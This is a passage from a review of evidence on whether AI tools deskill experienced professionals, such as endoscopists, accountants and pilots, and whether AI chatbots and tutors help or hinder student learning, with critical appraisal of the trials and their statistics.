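Frequent interruptions can also lose their effect. *Who Does What?* (2026), a study of the roles people give to language models, notes that physicians can develop "alert fatigue", and cites work in which cognitive forcing may have worsened automation bias. Buçinca and colleagues therefore suggest interrupting people only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. The AI's uncertainty could help identify those cases, but then the tool would not interrupt people when the AI was confidently wrong. It could catch some of those errors by also asking people for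 their own answers to a few random questions.

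## Do experienced professionals lose skill when they work with AI?

To find out whether a skill built up over decades fades with disuse, researchers have to measure how well the same professionals work without AI before they get used to it, and again afterwards. An hour-long experiment is too short for this. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, and the results conflict.

In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist (a doctor trained in the procedure) passes a flexible camera through the large bowel, then inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing the camera. One main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyse the live video and draw a box around anything that looks like a growth.

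The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to die of bowel cancer. But the rate is a rough measure of skill. A doctor who finds one of a patient's five adenomas gets the same credit as one who finds all five, and the rate also depends on how many patients have an adenoma to find.

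### Detection fell in Poland

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed an AI system that switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with 648 done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the system arrived, so that doctors had time to get used to it.

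| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, with AI off | Change (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | −6.0 points (−10.5 to −1.6) |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.01) |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) |

Only the change in the detection rate was statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the other two results as hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. This isn't convincing for the number of adenomas per examination, which fell by a fifth, as the detection rate did. That number varies more from patient to patient, so the same relative drop is harder to distinguish from chance.

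The result for advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, is more reassuring. But these are often large and easy to see, so a less careful doctor may still find them while missing others. They are also rare, and the interval includes a fall in detection of about half.

### Were the patients different?

Patients in the later period were slightly younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62, and younger people have fewer adenomas, but age alone can't explain the result. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. At those rates, the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 points to cause a six-point fall in detection, far more than a three-year drop in the median age would normally involve. The later group also included more men, who tend to have more adenomas. The fall remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted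 for age and sex.

Unrecorded differences between patients are a bigger worry. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and these patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age. More than a third of patients had no recorded reason for their examination. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also notes that it is unclear whether the later patients examined without AI were selected purely at random.

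In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, compared with 28.4% without AI in the earlier period. Yet in randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by about eight points on average. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, or doctors had become less careful even when AI was helping them. The study's data don't show which, but a change in patients would explain both low rates in the later period without any loss of skill.

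The total number of examinations also rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Withdrawal times, which show how long a doctor spends inspecting the bowel, would have helped check this, but the researchers didn't have them.

Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. At one of these, the rate fell by 12 percentage points from 39.7%. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. That would not explain the average fall across all four centres, unless they happened to introduce the AI after a few unusually good months.

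### Lost ability or changed habits?

Even if the AI did cause the fall, doctors may not have lost any ability. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, doubted that clinicians with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. They might have changed their habits instead. A doctor used to waiting for the AI to draw a box may search the screen less thoroughly when the AI is off.

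Budzyń and colleagues favour a similar explanation, that doctors become less motivated and focused when they make decisions without AI. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when they used AI. Whether a doctor can't see a growth or doesn't look for it makes no difference to the patient, but it does affect the remedy, because a reminder might be enough to correct a habit, while a lost ability would take practice to rebuild.

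### No decline in Japan or Norway

A Japanese hospital installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and its endoscopists worked in both kinds of room. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed them from 2021 to 2023. The analysis covered 4,712 patients, half of them examined with AI. The researchers matched the two halves by propensity score, estimating each patient's chance of being examined with AI from characteristics such as age, then pairing patients with similar chances.

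Okumura and colleagues tracked performance with a running total. In a simple version with a target rate of 25%, a doctor gains 0.75 for each examination in which they find an adenoma and loses 0.25 for each one in which they don't. On a graph, the total stays roughly level if the doctor is on target, and a lasting change in performance bends the line up or down. In examinations without AI, doctors who had started with detection rates of at least 25% improved, and the others showed no significant change.

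This is a much longer period than three months, but the matching only makes patients examined with AI comparable to those examined without it. Measuring skill loss requires comparing early examinations without AI to later ones. Doctors may also have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could have hidden a loss, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. An editorial in *Endoscopy*, "Long-term learning and not deskilling", calls the findings reassuring but notes that they come from a single centre and that the study team included developers of the AI system.

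The matching may not have worked fully either. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, pointed out that doctors found more invasive cancers without AI than with it, and suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese team reported 31 such cancers without AI and 16 with it. They argued that because the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, the difference probably reflected unmeasured differences between the patients. That is a reasonable defence of the AI, but it also means that the two groups were less alike than the matching intended.

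In a newer study from Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they had it and after it was removed. The six experienced endoscopists found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of five millimetres or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. Three of them did better at the end than at the beginning, and three did worse.

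After adjustment, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors runs from a fall of roughly five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss is possible. The study didn't count smaller growths, so it could also have missed a decline in finding those. Because the AI didn't help these doctors find more polyps, they may never have come to depend on it.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both the Polish and the Norwegian results could be right. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, so any effect on their habits would have been at its strongest. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI and could have recovered. This wouldn't explain the Japanese result, because those doctors also alternated between working with AI and without it.

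### Better results with the tool available

The largest study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), covers over 334,000 examinations at US Veterans Health Administration hospitals. The health service randomly chose 42 facilities to receive AI devices, and another 97 served as controls. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the sites with the device and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. Random selection and the control group make this much stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study.

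However, the study measured how well endoscopists performed when they had the tool, and skill loss would show up in examinations done without it. The researchers couldn't pick out those examinations because they had no record of which ones used the tool. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, about three-quarters of the endoscopists surveyed said they used it in more than 80% of their screening and surveillance examinations.

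Doctors' 54.9% detection rate with the device could have come about in two ways. Their unaided rate might have stayed at 50.7%, with the device adding 4.2 points. Or it might have fallen by six points, as in Poland, to 44.7%, with the device adding 10.2. Dominitz and colleagues therefore describe the effect on doctors' skills as undetermined.

### Little evidence from other specialties

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a US survey in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses said they were worried about losing their skills. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence that clinicians had lost skill after using AI and found only the Polish study.

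In radiology, it is still an open question whether deskilling happens and how much, according to *Radiology Staff Experiences With Integrating Artificial Intelligence Into Radiology Practice*, a case study of a Swedish hospital. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians became worse at detecting breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support, but this is an immediate change in behaviour and doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. For ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* says there is no direct evidence.

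### Accountants who lost their software

Companies rarely remove software that works, so few researchers see what its users have forgotten. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) studied one such removal at a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, specialised software had handled the accounts for the firm's fixed assets, such as equipment that loses value over several years. The software followed set procedures and did not use AI. In 2015 the firm replaced it with a general accounting system, and its accountants had to calculate the yearly loss in value themselves, usually in a spreadsheet.

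The accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks and had to relearn them. They felt that mistakes were likely, and the law can hold an accountant personally responsible for this work. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues call this loss of skill latent deskilling, because nobody noticed it until the automation stopped.

The study describes how skill loss can happen, but not how common or large it is. The researchers interviewed 16 people and did not test anyone's skills. In the first 13 interviews, only three people mentioned the old software, and only two of them worked directly on fixed assets.

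A follow-up paper, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023), describes a loop in which people who rely on automation become complacent. They pay less attention to what the system is doing, check its output less and do less to maintain their own competence. As their skills fade, they rely on the system more, and they and their managers may not notice the loss. This is close to Bainbridge's account of plant operators, applied to office work.

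### Which skills pilots keep

Some skills last much longer than others without practice. In a 1971 experiment, researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots were still good at hand-eye tasks, such as scanning the instruments and working the controls, but had become significantly worse at cognitive tasks, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and doing mental calculations.

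Airline pilots today fly often but leave much of the work to computers. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator and switched off different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying time.

The pilots' hand-eye skills were mostly intact. On arrival at the airport, they missed 15% of their speed targets with the main aids off and 8% on full autopilot, a difference that could be due to chance. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with these aids off, so the skill seems to survive with little use.

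The pilots made more frequent and more serious errors in the mental tasks of keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Casner called keeping that picture of the flight in one's head "flat-out intellectual work", according to Inside Science. All the pilots had learned to navigate without the computer, but none of them still practised it.

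Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how much skill anyone had lost. But they found a possible reason why some pilots kept more skill than others. Every couple of minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time with the main aids off. Performance on the cognitive tasks was related to how much a pilot's mind wandered while the automation was on. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that people who follow what a machine is doing may keep more of their skill than people who don't.

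If the same pattern holds elsewhere, diagnosis and accounting are more at risk than surgery. Colonoscopy combines the hand-eye skill needed to steer the camera with the sustained attention needed to spot a faint growth.

### Does a lost skill matter if the tool is always there?

Professionals have lost skills before without much harm. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. Dominitz compares the colonoscopy device to blind-spot indicators in cars. Drivers may come to depend on the indicators and have more accidents without them, but the indicators may also prevent many accidents.

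The veterans' figures show how large that trade-off could be. Suppose doctors' unaided detection rate really did fall to 44.7%, and the device is unavailable in a share *u* of examinations. The average detection rate would be

54.9(1 − *u*) + 44.7*u* = 54.9 − 10.2*u*

This equals the original 50.7% when *u* is about 41%, so patients as a group would be worse off only if the device were missing from more than four examinations in ten. Those examined without it would still be worse off. But in the Polish data, detection was lower after the AI arrived even when it was on, so if the cause was a loss of skill or care, the tool did not make up for it.

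Even if a colonoscopy system never breaks down, the doctor still has to expose and inspect the whole lining, because the system can mark only what the camera shows. In the veterans' study, the device did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer. Doctors who looked only for what the AI marks could miss more of these lesions, and the adenoma detection rate would not show it.

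Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but that this becomes a problem when they remain accountable for work they no longer understand. A surgeon who never needs to open an abdomen loses little by forgetting how, but an accountant who can no longer tell whether a tax report is right can't vouch for it by signing it.

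Deskilling may be reversible. Of the harms to learning, *AI as Teammate* (2026) considers deskilling the easiest to correct in principle, because people can resume the practice they gave up, and the easiest to detect, because they start to fail assessments they used to pass. But those failures appear only if somebody assesses people without the tool, which nobody had done at the Finnish firm.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

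Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works both with and without AI, in random order. To measure skill loss, such a trial would need to randomise the doctors' exposure to AI as well as the patients. For example, half of the endoscopists might use AI for a year while the other half worked without it. AI would be turned off for everyone on randomly chosen days, and the patients seen on those days would also be chosen at random.

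If unaided detection fell only among the doctors who used AI, neither a change in patients nor a busier schedule across all the sites could explain it. The researchers would then remove the AI and keep measuring to see whether and how quickly detection recovered. They would need to do this before the two groups swapped, because doctors who had already lost skill would not be a fair comparison group.

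The trial should also record withdrawal times and count growths of every type and size. The researchers could separate ability from habit by showing doctors recorded examinations and asking them to point out every growth. Doctors who did as well as before on this test but found fewer adenomas in their patients would have kept the ability and stopped looking as hard.

A rough formula gives the number of unaided examinations needed in each group:

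7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] ÷ (*p* − *q*)²

Here *p* and *q* are the detection rates in the two groups, and 7.84 is the value for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% would take about 820 examinations per group, and detecting a fall half as large would take about 3,400. Because examinations by the same doctor tend to resemble one another, the trial would need more examinations than this and many more than 19 doctors.

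The Veterans Health Administration has shown it can run a trial across 139 facilities. It has since bought the devices for all its sites, so it no longer has doctors without access to serve as a comparison group. It could still switch the devices off at randomly chosen sites for a few months and see whether the doctors' unaided detection rate starts low and then rises.

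## Do beginners learn less when an AI helps them?

Experienced endoscopists might lose a skill by relying on AI, whereas beginners may never learn it. The risk to beginners is easier to study with randomised trials. Several teams have run such trials, and their results range from clear harm to clear benefit.

### Taking the AI away without warning

Liu and colleagues ran three online experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved. The second experiment repeated the first with improvements, and the third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admission test.

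| | Solved after using AI | Solved without ever having AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped without ever having AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (fractions) | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Second experiment (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third experiment (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 16-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. To exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. But people with the chatbot could pass this check by copying its answers. This check and an attention check removed 25% of the group without AI but only 3% of the group with it. If everyone removed would have scored zero on the test problems, which is an extreme assumption, both groups would have averaged about 55% with those people included. The exclusions alone could therefore have produced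 the whole gap.

In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to exclude using a short test that everyone took before the chatbot appeared. They removed similar shares of both groups. The gap shrank to six points, an effect size of 0.19 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence, arguing that people who get used to instant answers give up sooner. Extra skipping accounts for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest comes from problems that people tried and got wrong, which fits the simpler explanation that they had practised less.

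Suddenly losing the AI may also have annoyed people. In the second and third experiments, the group without AI lost a sidebar too, but theirs contained only worked solutions they had already seen or general test-taking tips. Losing an AI that answers questions is probably more frustrating. The test also came immediately, so the experiments can't show whether the effect would last until the next day.

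### Asking for answers and asking for hints

After the second experiment, people who had access to the chatbot reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the test problems, and the 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%. The remaining 12% said they had not used it, and they solved 89%.

People chose for themselves how to use the chatbot, so the results don't establish that asking for answers harmed learning. Those who ignored the chatbot had much the same experience as the group without AI, yet scored 12 points higher. The chatbot can't have caused that difference, so the people who ignored it were probably more able or more motivated. People who wanted to finish quickly had good reason to ask for answers and little reason to try hard on the test, since they earned the same either way.

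Random assignment allows a fairer estimate, because the group without AI presumably also contained about 12% who would have ignored a chatbot. If the chatbot had no effect on people who ignored it, the whole six-point gap came from the other 88%, who lost about seven points on average (6 ÷ 0.88). That average covers everyone who used the chatbot, whether for answers or for hints.

These groups' scores on the initial test did not differ significantly, which is some evidence that they started out equally able. But the test had only three easy problems and could not measure how hard people were willing to work.

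### Learning a new programming tool

Most people in the fraction experiments had already learned fractions at school. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested how people learn something new. They recruited 52 people who regularly programmed in Python, most of them freelance or professional software developers. None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once.

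Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The effect size was 0.74, but with so few participants the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

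The AI did not save significant time either. Some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant and waiting for replies. But everyone with AI finished the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. Someone who can't find errors in code is also poorly equipped to judge code an AI has written.

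Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of people's screens and sorted those with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
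| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

The people who had the AI write code and then questioned it did best, so generating code may not prevent learning if the person works to understand it afterwards. But there were only two of them, and, as with the fractions, people chose their own approach, so better programmers may have asked better questions. The seven who asked only about concepts scored about the same as people without AI, so even thoughtful use of the assistant was not clearly better than working without it.

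Shen and Tamkin may have made matters worse by telling everyone to finish as fast as they could, which encourages people to hand the work to the AI. A student preparing for an exam has more reason to try to understand.

### A chatbot that holds back the answer

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested whether hints are better than answers by assigning nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey to three groups for maths practice. One group used GPT Base, a plain chatbot. Another used GPT Tutor, which gave hints instead of answers and drew on advice from teachers. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4. The third group had only ordinary resources such as the textbook. All the students later sat an exam without AI.

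An invented example shows what such a tutor withholds. Suppose a student has to solve 3*x* + 5 = 20 and asks for the answer. A plain chatbot subtracts 5 from both sides to get 3*x* = 15, divides by 3 and replies that *x* is 5. A tutor that gives hints would hold back:

1. **The first move.** It might ask which number the student could remove from the left-hand side, so that the student has to think of subtracting 5.
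2. **The working.** The student does the subtraction and writes 3*x* = 15. If the student writes 3*x* = 25 instead, the tutor can point to that line without correcting it.
3. **The final answer.** It might then ask how to get from 3*x* to *x*. The student divides by 3 and can check the result by putting it back into the equation.

KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* reports that students with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, and students with the tutor chatbot solved 127% more. On the exam, students who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI had averaged 60 marks, the plain chatbot's users would have averaged about 50.

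The tutor therefore prevented the harm, but more than doubling the number of solved practice problems produced no visible gain on the exam.

Students could not choose between the two chatbots, so the trial is much stronger evidence on answers and hints than people's own reports of how they used an AI. But the teachers' advice may have made the tutor more accurate as well as less likely to give answers, and the trial can't separate the two effects. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, most students with the plain chatbot simply asked for the answer, which was right only 51% of the time, so many copied faulty working. Current models rarely get school maths wrong, which removes that source of harm but makes copying more tempting.

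An AI tutor can eventually reveal the answer and still help students learn. Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, built a tutor for a Harvard physics course. KQED reports that it encouraged students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. Kestin also gave it the feedback notes prepared for the class. According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), each of the 194 students in the study had one lesson with the tutor and another in a class where students worked on problems together and the lecturer gave feedback. A test straight afterwards showed that students had learned roughly twice as much from the tutor as in the class.

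This result is impressive because the comparison was with good teaching. But it rests on only two lessons with students at a highly selective university, and it doesn't show how much they remembered a month later.

### Tutors in ordinary classrooms

In 2026, researchers reported on much longer trials in schools. *Teaching with Gemini*, by Google's LearnLM team and the organisation Fab AI, describes one in Sierra Leone with 1,763 students in 48 maths classes. Half the classes, chosen at random, used Guided Learning, a study mode in Google's chatbot Gemini, in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks.

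The teacher ran each of these lessons and began by introducing the topic. Students then worked on it in pairs, using Gemini on a shared tablet or computer. After a class discussion, the teacher summed up the main points. Of Gemini's messages, 76% contained guiding questions and only 2% gave direct solutions.

Students in these classes scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on a test that an outside organisation wrote and administered (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). That would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The LearnLM team equates the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. This figure is large for eight weeks because typical progress there is slow. The conversion implies that students advance by only about 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations a year.

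The benefit rose by about 0.2 for each standard deviation higher a student's initial score was. At that rate, a student one standard deviation below average would have gained only about 0.06, and a student one standard deviation above average about 0.45. Wood's observation that children who know less are also less able to use help may apply here, although the LearnLM team suspects that motivation and weak reading or digital skills matter too.

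The trial tested Gemini together with devices and these structured lessons. Students in the other classes had neither the devices nor the lessons, though their teachers had received the same training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from Gemini itself. Some students also missed a test. The AEA RCT Registry, where the team had registered its plans, lists 1,637 students at the end but only 1,423 with results from both rounds.

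The results from Tennessee were much less encouraging. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) followed 18 middle schools for two years. In each school, they randomly chose one or two of the three year groups to use Khan Academy, an online practice platform, in daily sessions for students who were behind in maths. The platform included Khanmigo, an AI tutor that asks guiding questions instead of giving answers.

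Students in these year groups gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. The estimated gain for a student who took part for a full year was 0.14. Earlier research on Khan Academy without an AI tutor found similar gains per hour of practice. Many students in the comparison groups used other practice software, so the trial did not isolate the effect of the tutor.

Most students barely used Khanmigo. Although 96% tried it at least once, the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word replies or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but this did not detectably change how often students wrote. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that a keen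 student could use the technology as a good tutor, but that "most students don't use it that way".

Low use is common. LA School Report describes another AI tutoring programme in which students were supposed to spend an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another.

AI tutors do better when a tutoring session is already under way. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi at five British secondary schools, in which expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted before sending it. The 165 students solved 66.2% of new problems on later topics after this help, compared with 60.7% after help from human tutors alone. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent gains from AI and human tutors on material for the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. It counted differences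 of up to a quarter of a standard deviation as equivalent, so one kind of tutor could still be somewhat better.

A trial in England of Medly, an AI platform for revising for GCSE science exams, also found a benefit. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports an effect size of 0.33 over students' usual revision. However, 31% of the students who took the first test did not take the second, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. The estimate could be too high or too low, depending on which students left.

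### Tools designed by university instructors

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) let instructors build whatever AI tools they thought would help their students. The trial enrolled 7,200 students over three semesters, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly chose which classes would use the tools immediately and which would wait a term.

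Some of the instructors built coaches that questioned students about their reasoning, and others built tutors for exam practice or simulated companies whose staff students could interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before they could see an answer. This was sometimes hard to enforce. One professor changed the chatbot's instructions several times, but it kept answering the discussion questions.

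Li and colleagues compared exam scores with those from earlier years of the same classes, then compared the change in classes with the tools to the change in classes without them. They estimated that the tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.59. The exams were typically supervised and on paper, so students could not use AI in them.

The interval is wide despite the thousands of students, because the researchers assigned whole classes and had exam results from only 44 class-terms during the experiment. The instructors knew they were testing their own inventions and may have put more effort into those courses. Students' recorded engagement did not change, which is slightly surprising if the tools worked by getting them to practise more, but the records captured little of what they did outside class.

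Several earlier studies, including the one by Bastani and colleagues, found that AI harmed learning. Li and colleagues think their own trial succeeded because instructors adapted the AI to their classes, whereas most earlier studies imposed one tool on everyone. This is plausible, and it fits the Harvard result, where the lecturer also built the tutor. But Li and colleagues did not compare instructor-designed tools with a standard one, and their trial was too small to show which designs worked. Their results may also differ from those of the Turkish trial simply because most of the university instructors made students attempt a problem first, whereas the plain chatbot that caused the clear harm in Turkey gave students answers.

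### Questions about a decision with no right answer

Most of these trials tested maths, science or programming, where an answer is right or wrong. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) examined how students reason about a decision with no single correct answer. In this Greek-led study, 270 students, aged about 14 on average, considered how a community should respond to climate change.

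One group of 90 investigated the question with an AI assistant, another did the same investigation with printed questions and a teacher's help, and the third had ordinary lessons on the same material.

The assistant asked for evidence, raised objections and pointed out people whose interests a student had overlooked, but it would not make the decision. Before and after the lessons, each student completed worksheets on seven steps, from defining the problem to planning how to monitor the results. Markers gave each step one to four points, so totals could range from 7 to 28.

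| | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation with AI | 12.3 | 18.3 | 6.0 |
| Investigation without AI | 12.7 | 17.3 | 4.6 |
| Ordinary lessons | 12.3 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

This study is unusually informative because one group did the investigation without AI. The group with AI gained 3.4 points more than the group taught with ordinary lessons. About 2.0 of those points came from the investigation and 1.4 from adding the AI. The AI's contribution had an effect size of 0.69 and was largest for planning how to carry out and monitor a decision.

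Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to the three groups, and not at random. If each group had only a few classes, one unusually good teacher could account for much of the difference between groups. Students who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources gained more, but so did students who sent it more messages, and diligent students may do more of both.

### What could explain the split?

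The effect sizes below are not directly comparable. Effects are usually larger on a quiz about what people have just studied than on a broad maths test, and the comparison groups ranged from people working alone to students in well-taught classes.

| | How learners used the AI | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Freely, with answers on request | Three problems straight afterwards | −0.19 |
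| Shen and Tamkin | Freely, with full solutions on request | Quiz straight afterwards | −0.74 |
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Freely, during practice | Exam without AI | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, tutor | Hints only, during practice | Exam without AI | No clear difference |
| *Teaching with Gemini* | In pairs, in lessons led by a teacher, for about 15 hours | Outside test | +0.26 |
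| Oreopoulos and Low | Optional hints, which students seldom requested | School district's regular test | +0.06 to +0.08 |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by each instructor, for a term | Mostly supervised exams | +0.32 |
| Gousopoulos | Questions from the AI in supervised lessons | Individual worksheets | +0.69 over the same lessons without AI |

The best-supported explanation for the differing results is that some chatbots give learners the answers and others don't. All the clear losses in the table occurred where learners could get a full solution on request, and Bastani's trial compared the two kinds of chatbot directly. A learner who is given the solution can skip the work the exercise was meant to make them do.

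But a tutor that withholds answers can help only if students use it. In Tennessee, students mostly ignored Khanmigo, which gave only hints. The Sierra Leone trial also took place in compulsory lessons, with a tutor, Gemini, that rarely gave solutions. Working with Gemini was the lesson, whereas Khanmigo was an optional extra beside the exercises. More use should increase both the benefit of a good tutor and the harm of a tool that just gives answers, so hours of use are little help in judging the effect on learning unless we know what learners did in that time.

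The effect probably also depends on what the AI replaced. In the fraction and programming experiments, it replaced people's own practice, while in Sierra Leone it replaced part of ordinary teaching, and qualified teachers are scarce there. The same tutor might help less in a school with excellent teachers, although the Harvard result suggests it could still help some.

Learners did worse on both immediate quizzes and a later exam after using a chatbot that gave answers, and better on both kinds of test after using some of the tutors, so the type of test does not fully explain why the results differ. Tests given months after learners stop using the AI would be more informative, because the effect of slightly less effort on one afternoon may disappear, while a gap in basic knowledge could make later topics harder.

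The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* tested whether the length of the study, the type of test, the kind of task or the AI model explained why results differed, and found that none did so significantly. These categories may be too coarse. Both of Bastani's chatbots ran on GPT-4 and served the same purpose in the same schools, so a comparison by model or task would treat them as identical.

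*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in the same Tennessee district that varied some of these features separately. The researchers randomised whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after a mistake. Students with AI help were more likely to get the next question right, but the gains on a short test a week later were small and uncertain. Results were most promising when the tutor was part of a routine that kept students practising until they had answered three questions in a row correctly.

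## Does everyday use of chatbots weaken critical thinking?

Most of the trials with students tested what they had learned in one subject. A broader worry is that people who ask a chatbot about everything, from work emails to arguments with a partner, become worse at critical thinking in general. Researchers have studied this mainly through surveys, brain recordings and chat logs, but few have tested how well people reason without AI.

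Definitions of critical thinking vary, but most include questioning evidence, noticing assumptions and considering alternatives. Critical thinking is partly an ability and partly a habit, since someone may be able to find the flaw in an argument but not bother to look for it.

### What people report about their own thinking

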